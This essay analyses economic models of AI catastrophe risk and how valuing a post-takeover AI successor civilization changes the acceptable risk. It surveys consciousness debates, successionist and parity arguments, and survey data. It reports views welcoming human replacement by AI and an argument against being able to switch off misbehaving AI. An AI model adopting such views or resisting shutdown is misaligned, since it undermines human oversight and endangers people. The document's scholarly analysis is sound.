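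Let z be the flow of welfare in the successor world, divided by the number of people alive today so that it is comparable with human flow utility, which is 6 at present. A z of 3 could mean one AI mind for every living person, each half as well off as people are now, or ten minds per person, each a twentieth as well off. Up to a constant multiplier for population and discounting, expected welfare is

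e^(−δT) · u(c) + (1−e^(−δT)) · z, where c = c₀e^(gT).

The first term is human welfare multiplied by the chance that humans survive, and the second is the successors' welfare multiplied by the chance that they take over.

Running the AI for slightly longer raises human welfare at the rate g·u′(c)·c, where u′(c) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. It also brings a risk δ of losing u(c) and getting z instead. The planner stops when the two balance:

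(u(c)−z) / (u′(c)·c) = g/δ.

Lashkari's general version has the same structure, with the difference in utility between no catastrophe and catastrophe in the place of u(c)−z.

With logarithmic utility, u(c) is 6 + log c if today's consumption is 1, and u′(c)·c is always 1. Since log c equals gT, the best running time is

T* = (g/δ − 6 + z) / g.

If the optimal running time is negative, the planner never switches the AI on. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner runs the AI for 40 years when z is zero, as in Jones's original result. Each extra unit of z adds ten years. The table shows the running time and total risk for several values of z, under logarithmic utility and under utility with a curvature of 2.

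| Successor flow z | Log utility, 1% yearly risk | Log utility, 2% yearly risk | γ = 2, 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10 years, 10% | never | 1 year, 1% |
| 0 | 40 years, 33% | never | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 3 | 70 years, 50% | 20 years, 33% | 10 years, 10% |
| 6 | 100 years, 63% | 50 years, 63% | 24 years, 21% |

In the first column, assuming that successors have half of today's human welfare lengthens the run from 40 years to 70 and raises the total risk from a third to a half. If the AI does not cause a catastrophe, people end up about 1,100 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times.

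The change is larger at a yearly risk of 2 percent, where Jones found that the planner should shut the AI down immediately, even with logarithmic utility. A year of human life is worth six years of consumption, so a 2 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 12 percent of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gained from growth. If the successors are worth z on the same scale, the catastrophe loses only 6−z. The planner should then run the AI if z exceeds 1, which means the successor world has more than a sixth of today's human welfare.

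This reversal does not depend on the curvature of the utility function. Jones adjusts the function so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption at any curvature, and the planner therefore switches the AI on whenever δ·(6−z) is less than g. Curvature does affect how long the AI then stays on.

At a curvature of 2, u(c) is 7 − 1/c. The stopping condition becomes (7−z)·c − 1 = g/δ, and with a yearly risk of 1 percent the planner stops when consumption reaches

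c* = 11 / (7−z)

times today's level. A z of 3 raises this from 1.57 to 2.75, which takes only about five and a half extra years of growth, compared with 30 extra years under logarithmic utility. Successors make a catastrophe less costly in both cases, but at a curvature of 2 further riches soon add too little welfare to justify even the smaller loss.

If successors are as well off as people are today (z = 6), no yearly risk is high enough to stop the planner from switching the AI on. Under logarithmic utility, growth keeps making human life better, and eventually people have enough to lose that the planner switches the AI off. The AI runs for 1/δ years, where δ is the yearly risk, so the total risk is 63 percent whether the yearly risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. At a curvature of 2, human flow utility can never exceed 7. If z is 7 or more, the planner never switches the AI off, because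 successors are better off than humans could ever become.

Economists disagree about which curvature is realistic. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, based on estimates of how people trade consumption over time and respond to risk. Lashkari cites studies of how the amount people will pay for safety rises with income. In those studies, the value of a life rises by an estimated 0.5 to 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, which implies a curvature of only 0.3 to 0.8. In that range, with a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner would never switch the AI off even if successors were worth nothing. The evidence therefore allows even longer running times than those under logarithmic utility.

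These results depend on the assumption that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. When Houlden allowed for 2 percent growth without AI, the best running time at nearly logarithmic utility fell from 37 years to 15. Each unit of z would still add about ten years, so successors would make a larger proportional difference.

### The wrong of killing people

In all these formulas, the deaths of everyone alive are a loss of welfare that enough AI welfare can offset. Many people would reject this. They might think that killing someone is wrong over and above the welfare it destroys, or that a happy newcomer does nothing to compensate the person who died. A planner who agrees can subtract a penalty K from the value of the successor world:

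δ* = (U₁−U₀) / (U₁−V+K).

If successors are worth exactly as much as the human future, even a modest penalty lowers the cutoff sharply, because near parity the cutoff is very sensitive to the successors' value. In Jones's case with faster growth alone, a penalty equal to a tenth of the human future's value lowers the cutoff from 100 percent to 34 percent.

One way to choose K is to assume that AI welfare can replace that of future generations but cannot make up for the lives of people now alive. K is then the discounted welfare that people now alive would have had. If births and deaths both run at 1 percent a year, K is about two thirds of U₀ in Jones's calibration, because discounting shrinks the share that belongs to later generations. Successors as valuable as the human future would then raise the cutoff only from 4.9 percent to about 7 percent.

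Caring only about people who already exist does not always lead to caution, however. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts this person-affecting view and sets aside the possibility of digital minds with moral status. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If it succeeded and medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, Bostrom estimates that they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it raises their life expectancy when

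(1−x) · 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The rule has the same form as Jones's, with years of life in place of welfare. The successor world adds nothing because everyone whose interests count would be dead. The cutoff is so high because success multiplies remaining life by 35 and the simple version of the model does not discount distant years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33 percent. A planner who gives AI successors no value can therefore still accept far more risk than one who values them half as much as the human future.

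## Arguments for counting a world of AI successors as worth nothing

Economists seldom argue for valuing a world of AI successors at zero in their models, but philosophers and AI researchers have made arguments that could support it. Two are about the successor world itself, where there may be nobody who can feel anything, or the inhabitants may devote themselves to things of no worth. Two others would apply even to a happy and admirable AI civilization. One is that nothing that happens after human extinction affects how bad the extinction was. The other is that a public planner works for humans and should count only them.

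Showing that a world of AI successors would be disappointing is not enough to justify valuing it at zero. It might still be worth a tenth as much as the human future, and the right value would then be 0.1.

### A society with nobody in it

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes how a rich and technically advanced society could end up containing no welfare. In one scenario, people copy their minds onto computers and compete for work. To save money, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules, which do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally make the decisions about their lives. Cheaper rivals drive those who insist on thinking for themselves out of business. Eventually the economy consists of modules trading with one another, and it is far more capable than today's, but perhaps nobody in it feels anything. Bostrom called this an "uninhabited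 society", and later a Disneyland with no children.

Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. In his view, the catastrophe would be that the world lacked machines that are conscious and whose welfare matters. He compares the modules to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for human beings.

In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why they expect an AI takeover to produce a world without consciousness. Chess computers beat the best human players without feeling anything. AIXI, a one-line equation for an ideal planner with unlimited computing power, contains no step that looks like awareness. Even in people, they argue, doing something and feeling it are separate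 events. A body with no brain would sneeze if it received the right nerve signals, but it wouldn't feel the sneeze. Consciousness may help humans think, but an AI might do the same mental work by other means, just as birds grind their food with a gizzard while mammals use teeth. An AI that started out somewhat conscious might even replace its consciousness with something more efficient, because a conscious system need not care about staying conscious.

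Their examples show that some very capable systems are not conscious, but leave open whether a system could run a whole civilization without being conscious. Many philosophers think that the right kind of computation would produce experience. According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by the role it plays, so pain, for example, is whatever registers damage and drives a creature to avoid it. Computational functionalism adds that these roles are computations, which a machine could also carry out. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes this position as promising but highly debated.

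*The Changing Landscape* recounts a thought experiment from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. If surgeons replaced each neuron in someone's brain with a tiny device that did the same job, the person would presumably stay conscious throughout and end up with a conscious artificial brain. Hinton concludes that artificial networks that perform similar computations may have experiences too.

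A sceptic can object to the last step because today's AI systems do not copy a brain neuron by neuron, or doubt that a device could do everything a living cell does. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, in which case even a perfect simulation of a brain might not be conscious.

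In October 2026 Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi took this case to a wider scientific audience in *Nature*. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* concludes that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, objects to how they separate intelligence from consciousness. They define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that any ability a researcher could measure in an AI counts as intelligence, even if the same ability goes with consciousness in people. Fleming argues that this rules out AI consciousness by argument, so that no experiment could change the conclusion. He would rather test whether abilities such as monitoring one's own thoughts require biology. If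 some biological process did matter, he adds, engineers might one day reproduce it in silicon.

According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), researchers broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious but agree much less about why, and some of the limitations they point to could soon disappear. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the theories of consciousness as a "confusing cacophony" that draws on metaphysics, biology, physics and computer science. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that no available test can settle whether an AI is conscious and that the evidence on both sides is weak. *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) argues that the evidence is strong enough to make dismissing the possibility unreasonable. In a survey reported in *Subjective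 Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), AI researchers' median estimate was a 70 percent chance of conscious AI by 2100.

AI systems' statements about themselves do little to settle whether they are conscious. *The state of AI consciousness research* reports that when researchers leave two copies of Anthropic's model Claude to talk without a task, the conversation turns to their own consciousness in 90 to 100 percent of runs. But the models learned to talk from text written by conscious people, and would probably produce such conversations whether or not they felt anything.

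These arguments do not justify a value of exactly zero. Even Seth and colleagues conclude only that conscious silicon AI is unlikely. A successor civilization also would not have to stay on silicon. If consciousness requires something like a living body, advanced AI systems could build beings that have one, provided they had a reason to.

The link between consciousness and moral importance is also uncertain. Fleming suggests that people may come to accept that AI systems have the mental functions they associate with consciousness and still deny that those systems matter morally. Moral status might instead rest on features of living things, he suggests, such as frailty and the constant effort of staying alive. This would support assigning zero value to a world of AI successors even if they had rich mental lives. In contrast, Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, argues in a podcast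 interview that a being with real desires can arguably be better or worse off depending on whether those desires are fulfilled, and that desire may not require experience. If so, even the society that Bostrom called uninhabited could contain welfare.

### Goals that produce nothing of worth

The successor world could lack value even if its inhabitants were conscious. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the workers of the future are conscious, but competition has eliminated humour, love, art and play, and they spend their lives on dull work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

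Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that something at least this bad would almost certainly follow if AI did not inherit human values in detail. Such a future, he wrote, would contain "almost nothing of worth". His reasoning is that a good life depends on many things at once, and that removing just one of them can ruin the rest. He gives three examples:

- A mind that shares every human value except the dislike of repetition finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
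- A mind that values human feelings, but not the things the feelings are about, feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either.
- A mind that values everything except experience makes real discoveries, and nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent mind would not necessarily get bored or see endless repetition as pointless. Any capable system needs to try new things for a while to find out what works, but once it has found the best option, a system that maximizes some quantity has no reason to do anything else. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to build them that way, not because intelligence requires it.

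Some technologists regard this attitude as parochial. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed everyone, given that humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in another part of their supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. They say that they too would welcome strange minds with values unlike their own, and that they want humanity to build such minds one day. But they argue that most possible AI systems would not share this tolerance. An AI that cared only about its own goal would take all the resources within reach and prevent any other civilization from existing there, so people who want a varied future can't get one by giving such an AI control.

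Soares illustrates the point with a parable. An engineer who values complexity is reassured because a new AI's goals will be complex. The AI kills everyone and turns galaxy after galaxy into puppet shows in which no two puppets ever say the same thing. The shows are complex, but they have no audience, and the AI feels nothing as it makes them. It also burns the planets of young alien civilizations. If a takeover would lead to this, the value of the resulting world may be below zero, since a lifeless Earth would have left the aliens alone.

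Critics reply that this argument judges civilizations by human standards, so only human-like ones can pass. Yudkowsky agrees but doesn't consider this a flaw. He argues that anyone who hopes for a wonderful alien future is also using a standard stored in a human brain, and that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no standard by which a wonderful future would be better. A planner has to use some measure of value, so critics who reject Yudkowsky's still need to propose another.

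The criticism has more force when it comes from economists, because they normally let people judge for themselves what makes their lives go well. An economist who adds up welfare counts a stamp collector's pleasure in stamps without asking whether stamps deserve it. By the same method, if Growiec and Prettner's paperclip AI were conscious and took great satisfaction in paperclips, that satisfaction would count in full. So would the bliss of the mind that replays one experience forever, which Yudkowsky regards as nearly worthless. An economist who wants to use his argument must therefore judge the successors' tastes, though the models take human tastes as given.

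Another weakness is the step from "most possible goals" to the goals that AI systems will actually have. Developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing rather than picking their goals at random. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this training will probably make the systems' internal workings mimic at least some aspects of human consciousness. Several AI systems might also take over together and have to compete or cooperate, which could reward curiosity or fairness. These possibilities make the outcome harder to predict, but they don't show that the resulting world would be good. A small departure from human values might still be enough to spoil it, as Yudkowsky argues.

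Yudkowsky claims that, with very high probability, the future would contain almost nothing of worth. He and Soares also allow a small chance that conscious AI systems would kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilization, with art and care for one another. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* they call this outcome "less tragic" than a complete wasteland, so they can't be giving both the same value.

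### Only the way humanity ends

Some moral philosophers would not count AI successors when judging how bad human extinction is, even if the successors were certain to be conscious, happy and kind.

One classification of views about extinction separates the process of dying out from the later state in which no humans exist. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because the process causes suffering and cuts lives short. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of whatever the world loses by having no humans in it afterwards. On pro-extinctionist views, a world without humans would be better than one with them, although most people who hold these views condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

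Two hypothetical cases show how far apart the views are. In the first, a catastrophe kills 99 percent of humanity, but the survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing the last 1 percent as well would be much worse than killing the first 99, because it would also destroy everything later generations might have achieved. On an equivalence view, the last 1 percent of deaths are no worse than any others. In the second, an AI convinces everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the last people die peacefully in old age. This could be the greatest loss in history on a further-loss view, but someone with an equivalence view would find nothing to regret.

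An equivalence view directly supports assigning zero value to a world of AI successors. It holds that the badness of an AI takeover lies entirely in how people died, so the takeover is equally bad whether a flourishing AI civilization or a barren planet follows.

Someone who holds an equivalence view could believe that AI systems have rich inner lives, campaign against mistreating them, and still give the successor world no weight when judging how bad human extinction would be. Similarly, a court sentencing a murderer does not consider whether the people who moved into the victim's house are happy there, even though their happiness is real and it would be wrong to harm them.

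An economist who relies on an equivalence view must apply it to humans as well. If the world that follows extinction is irrelevant, then so are all the human generations that would have been born. Jones's planner counts those generations, and so does Growiec and Prettner's. Combining their treatment of future humans with an equivalence theorist's treatment of AI successors would mean counting the unborn generations as a loss while ignoring anything that might take their place.

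Leaving the unborn out of both sides of the gamble changes Jones's results less than one might expect. If births and deaths each run at 1 percent a year, the future welfare of people now alive is worth about 213 without advanced AI and 226 with faster growth. The cutoff is then 1 − 213/226, or about 5.5 percent before rounding the inputs, compared with 4.9 percent when the planner also counts later generations. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff drops from 29 percent to about 22 percent, because the larger future population no longer counts. The fear and pain of dying in a catastrophe would lower both cutoffs.

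Equivalence views are also an incomplete defence of the zero, because they cover only the badness of human extinction, not the creation of the beings that replace humans. Many people think that there is no duty to create happy people but that it is wrong to create miserable ones. A planner who combined that principle with an equivalence view would value happy successors at zero and suffering successors below zero. Zero would then be the highest possible value for the successor world, and any real chance of suffering would make its expected value negative.

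On further-loss views, the value of the successors depends on what would be lost without humanity. If the main loss is happy lives, happy AI systems could make up for much of it. They could also preserve other things people fear losing, by finishing a scientific theory of the universe or making choices on moral grounds. They could do less to make up for the loss of particular human things, such as songs, family celebrations and jokes. Most of these views imply that a good AI civilization would have some positive value.

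Pro-extinctionist views don't support the models. If human life does more harm than good, the human future has negative value, and a dead world, with a value of zero, would be better. The planner would then have no reason to avoid a catastrophe except the harm done by the killing. The successor world might be better or worse than the human one, depending on how much suffering or environmental damage the AI systems caused.

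### Whose interests a public planner serves

A government might have a simpler reason to leave AI successors out. Public bodies use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a policy does more good than harm, and the analyst must always decide who has standing, meaning whose welfare or preferences count. An analyst who works for a city counts the city's residents. When assessing a burglar-alarm scheme, the analyst would usually leave out the profits that burglars stand to lose. An AI that had killed everyone would seem to have an even weaker claim to be counted than the burglars do.

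This is probably the best way to understand the "human-centric" planner in Growiec and Prettner's model. The planner does not have to believe that AI welfare is impossible or unimportant, just as a lawyer who represents one side does not have to believe that the other side has no interests.

People might also want humanity to continue for its own sake, and a planner who serves them should respect that wish. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes a view on which humanity itself has value that we should conserve, beyond any welfare that future people would enjoy. People often feel this way about an old building or a painting. Someone who loves a particular painting would not burn it in exchange for another that experts considered equally good.

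Surveys only partly support the idea that the public sees humanity's survival in this way. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments with about 2,500 people in the United States and Britain. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or the one between 80 percent dead and extinction.

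In the basic version of the question, only about 23 percent of the American participants chose the second difference, the answer Parfit would have given. The others seem to have thought mainly about the number of deaths, as an equivalence theorist would. The share choosing the second difference rose to about 44 percent when the victims were zebras and 47 percent when the catastrophe sterilized people without killing them. It was about 77 percent when participants read that humanity would go on to build a utopia unless it went extinct.

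People therefore care about what happens after a catastrophe when a question draws their attention to it, and they care more when the future would be good. This suggests that they care about what the future contains, not only whether the human species survives, and a good AI civilization might contain some of what they value. The experiments did not test whether people would value such a civilization, however, because everyone in the imagined futures was human.

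In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. They asked participants what people would owe to AI systems with subjective experience, which they defined as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain.

Participants thought such systems deserved some moral concern, but not much. More agreed than disagreed that the systems should have some protections, such as respect and protection by law. Support for protecting the systems' welfare was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses. Participants were largely divided on whether to protect AI welfare for its own sake. They were least willing to grant autonomy or political rights such as voting. Forty-nine percent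 of the public and 35 percent of the researchers favoured rights to things like energy, maintenance and self-development, which any successor civilization would need.

Many people would prefer that AI systems with feelings never exist. Among the public, 41 percent agreed that developers should never build them and 31 percent disagreed. Among the researchers, 17 percent agreed and 59 percent disagreed. Most of the public also thought that AI systems with feelings would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

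Dreksler and colleagues' results suggest that most people would deny AI systems a vote, but not that most people regard the welfare of AI systems as worth nothing. The researchers did not ask whether a world of AI systems would be better than a dead one.

The survey also found that the median member of the public would need to be 67 percent confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the median researcher 65 percent. Someone who applied this rule strictly would give the successors no weight until reaching that level of confidence, whereas the planner in the models, who maximizes expected welfare, would give them some weight at any probability above zero. A public official who wanted to follow voters' rule could therefore defend a value of exactly zero until voters became confident enough.

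Denying AI systems standing does not always make the successor world worth zero. If cost-benefit analysis counts what people want, it should include their wishes about the world after their deaths. Some people would like to leave a worthy civilization behind even if it had no humans in it, while others would prefer a lifeless planet to one inherited by their killers. Depending on how strong these wishes are, the successor world could have a positive or negative value even if no AI has standing. Its value is exactly zero only if the planner ignores such wishes or they happen to cancel out.

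The restriction to humans also has uncomfortable precedents. Governments have excluded slaves, women and the inhabitants of colonies from the groups whose interests they served. An analyst working for a legislature of slave owners could have accurately reported what its constituents wanted and still have been badly wrong about whether slavery did more good than harm. Barnett calls the restriction speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that machine minds with experiences, desires and the ability to make their own decisions could have moral status, and that people should reform their moral norms and institutions to prepare. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), however, they caution against simply applying human norms to beings that may differ from humans in important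 ways.

A defender of the restriction can point out that slaves already existed and lived under the laws that ignored them, whereas the successors would exist only if the catastrophe happened. But the models count future humans, who don't exist yet either. The comparison with burglars also weakens over time. The AI systems that carried out the killing might deserve no consideration, but a successor civilization could last for millions of years, and nearly all its members would have had no part in the killing.

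### Exactly zero or close to it

Equivalence views and giving standing only to humans can both support a value of exactly zero, because they are decisions about what to count. New evidence about the minds of AI systems would not change that value. To reach zero, a planner with an equivalence view must also leave out future human generations and hold that creating happy beings adds nothing. A planner who denies AI systems standing must also disregard what humans want to leave behind.

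Doubts about the successors' consciousness and goals are predictions, so they support only a low value for the successor world, rather than zero. The difference seems to matter little. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the successor world is as valuable as the human future without advanced AI, and a 98 percent chance that it is worth nothing. The successor ratio is then 0.02, and Jones's cutoff rises only from 4.9 to 5 percent.

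But AI systems can copy themselves, so their civilization could be far larger than a human one. If the same 2 percent chance applied to a world worth 50 times as much as the human future, the ratio would be 1, and the planner would accept any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. An economist who assigns zero value because the successors would probably lack consciousness or worthwhile goals therefore also needs a reason to think that their civilization would not be very large, or that each extra mind adds less value than the last.

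## Arguments that AI successors are worth as much as humanity or more

Successionists hold that replacement by sufficiently worthy AI would be good, or at least no loss. Parity theorists expect an AI civilization to be worth about as much in the long run as a human one, but they do not want replacement and regard the deaths of everyone alive as a disaster. Because a catastrophe model represents the value of the successor world with a single number, an economist might code both views as a successor ratio of 1, even though only the successionists would welcome the outcome.

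### Who wants a successor, and what kind

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which became the best-known image of successionism. Human children inherit genes, language, knowledge and skills from their parents, and Moravec expected machines to inherit all of these except the genes. He thought people would live off the machines' work for a time and then fade away, like elderly parents whose children have left home. His case depends on the machines' descent from humanity and sets no minimum for how happy or kind they must be, so almost any capable machine that inherited human culture would count as humanity's offspring.

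Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, has made the most prominent recent case for succession. He gave a four-step argument in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. First, he says, nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people who have enhanced themselves with it.

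These steps are only a prediction of succession, and Sutton gives his reasons for welcoming it elsewhere. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI the next big step in the development of the universe and urges people to embrace it with courage and pride. He also compares AI systems to children. According to an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. In a lecture reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

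Sutton requires very little of a successor beyond intelligence. When his interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. He seems to expect successors to be conscious, since he told Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that human consciousness could go on "without meat humans", but he doesn't present consciousness as a condition that an AI must meet before people hand anything over.

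The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can support artificial creatures instead of us. He starts from a principle many people accept, that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if it takes only a fairly small sacrifice from us. He then assumes that people will one day be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, and that these creatures could have better lives than ours.

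Two conditions in this argument exclude a hostile takeover. The creators must choose the successors' traits, whereas nobody chooses the goals of a misaligned AI. The harm to people now alive must also be small, which might be the case if the last generation had no children but can't be if an AI kills everyone.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. The successor must be conscious, and it must have what he calls autopoiesis, a term from biology for self-creation, by which he means that it keeps developing new powers and new kinds of experience. The second trait reflects his interest in "potentia", Spinoza's word for the power by which a thing keeps itself in existence. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*,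 Shapiro (2026), who used to believe in replacement himself, takes potentia to mean roughly the spark of life. An unconscious AI would fail Faggella's test however intelligent it was, and Yudkowsky's imagined mind that replays one excellent experience forever would presumably fail it too.

In September 2025 Faggella organized an invitation-only Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Faggella asked them to think of consciousness as a flame and of humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He suggested that if AI could spread the flame much further, and have forms of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, people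 should let it. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

The guests wanted different things. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI, and accepted that only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. We also can't infer how common these opinions are in the industry from a gathering of invited enthusiasts.

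Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the label leaves out a larger group of technologists who reject rule by independent AI but hope that transformed humans, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers, will replace our biological species. An economist would have to decide whether those beings count as human before saying whether humanity had died out. Other people in the industry expect humans to survive under the permanent control of a benevolent AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco regard this as one of the better outcomes, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, discusses plans that would lead to it. This outcome would disempower humanity even if nobody died.

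### Parity without wanting replacement

In his essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that a civilization spread through space could eventually support far more than 10²³ human lives. Many longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, conclude that if extinction would prevent all of these lives, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth more than saving billions of people through faster technological progress. Matthew Barnett disputes this conclusion, though he does not argue for a successor.

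Barnett's reply, which he developed in 2025 and 2026, has four steps:

1. Bostrom's reasoning fits events that end all intelligent life on Earth, such as a large asteroid strike.
2. AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably carry on a civilization of their own.
3. An impartial utilitarian counts equal welfare equally, whoever enjoys it, and so has no reason to rank a human civilization above an equally happy AI one.
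4. AI therefore threatens a catastrophe of replacement, which would kill eight billion people but would leave most of the value of the long-term future in place.

In January 2026, Barnett described such an event as "a localized, short-term disaster rather than an astronomical one". He said he shares the concern about it, and he does not claim that AI systems would be better than people.

Commenters on his post questioned the first two steps. Charlie Guthmann pointed out that alien civilizations might exist, in which case even an asteroid strike might not leave the universe empty. Toby Tremlett worried that someone could misuse AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could keep themselves running. The power stations would then fail, leaving neither humans nor working AI systems. Tremlett's objection lowers the average value of an AI catastrophe, because some catastrophes would leave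 no successors, but neither objection refutes Barnett's contrast.

The third step establishes parity between an AI civilization and ours only with a further argument about what AI systems would be like. An impartial planner can't value a happy life less because an AI is living it, but the value of an AI civilization also depends on how many happy lives it would contain. Someone could accept all of Barnett's case against favouring our own species and still expect the successor world to be worth a tenth as much as ours, or ten times as much.

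Barnett expects economic pressure to produce AI agents with complex preferences, and he thinks training on human data will give them many human concepts. He also thinks it is confused to assume that biological brains have a special quality that computers can't reproduce. If he is right, the successor world would contain beings whose lives can go well or badly. That would make a value of exactly zero hard to defend, but it wouldn't show that the value is 1.

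Whether Barnett's word "localized" fits also depends on whether the planner discounts the future. Without discounting, eight billion people are less than one part in ten trillion of a future with 10²³ lives, so their deaths would hardly affect the comparison between two civilizations of that size. But economists do discount, and in Jones's calibration the people now alive account for about two thirds of the value of the human future. If the planner subtracts their lost welfare, even a successor civilization as good as the human one raises the acceptable risk only slightly.

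A parity theorist can therefore reject the longtermist argument and still want AI developers to be careful. Parity removes the limit on acceptable risk only if the planner lets AI welfare make up for the deaths as well as the lost generations. Barnett does not let it make up for the deaths. Because he values the two long futures equally, his decision depends on how AI might benefit or harm people alive today.

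### What ignorance can justify

People who expect an AI civilization to be worse than a human one often say that they have no way of knowing what it would be like. Barnett replies that it might be much better or much worse, and that we have little evidence either way, so we shouldn't assume it would be worse.

This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes without argument that AI successors would be worthless. But the planner needs a number, and suspending judgment does not provide one. The table shows four ways to represent not knowing the successors' value, each with two equally likely values, and applies them to Jones's baseline cutoff of 4.9 percent.

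| Equally likely values of the successor ratio | Average ratio | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 9.3% |
| 0 or 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 or 10 | 5.05 | none: replacement beats success |

Each row gives two possibilities equal weight, yet the cutoffs range from Jones's original figure to no limit. In the last row, the planner would prefer human extinction to a good AI future only because it doesn't know whether the successors would be ten times better or worse.

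That result also reverses when the planner changes the unit of measurement. If the planner sets the value of the AI civilization, rather than the human future, at 1, then the human future is worth either 10 or 0.1 with equal probability, or 5.05 on average. The same ignorance now leads the planner to favour humanity by the same margin. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which a person holding one of two sealed envelopes always seems to have a reason to swap. To escape it, the planner has to fix a common unit, such as an hour of a certain kind of pleasure, and the result then depends on estimates of how much of it each civilization would have.

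We also aren't equally ignorant about the two civilizations, because people know from their own lives that a human life can be worth living and have no such knowledge about any AI. Dylan Richardson, another of Barnett's commenters, lists some possibilities for AI: minds that exist only while they carry out a task, a single enormous mind, fleeting bursts of feeling, or agony that stops only when a human approves. The human future is also uncertain, and Guthmann notes that nobody has shown a humanity spread through space would do more good than harm. That uncertainty could make the human future less valuable than economists assume, but it gives no reason to expect an AI future to be equally valuable.

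The catastrophe itself is also some evidence about the value of the successor world. In the model, that world exists only if AI systems have killed everyone, and systems that do that are less likely than others to care about the welfare of beings who stand in their way. The planner therefore needs the value of the civilizations those systems would build, not the average across every civilization that AI might build. This complicates the argument that AI successors would be worth as much as humanity because they are trained on human data. Training that passes on human kindness makes the catastrophe less likely, so the takeovers that do happen will tend to be the ones where training failed to do so.

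Human beings have carried out conquests and massacres, and the conquerors' descendants have built societies that most people would consider valuable. A civilization founded by an AI that had killed everyone might also become valuable over time. But the conquerors had human feelings and loved their own children, and we can't assume that such an AI would have anything similar to build on.

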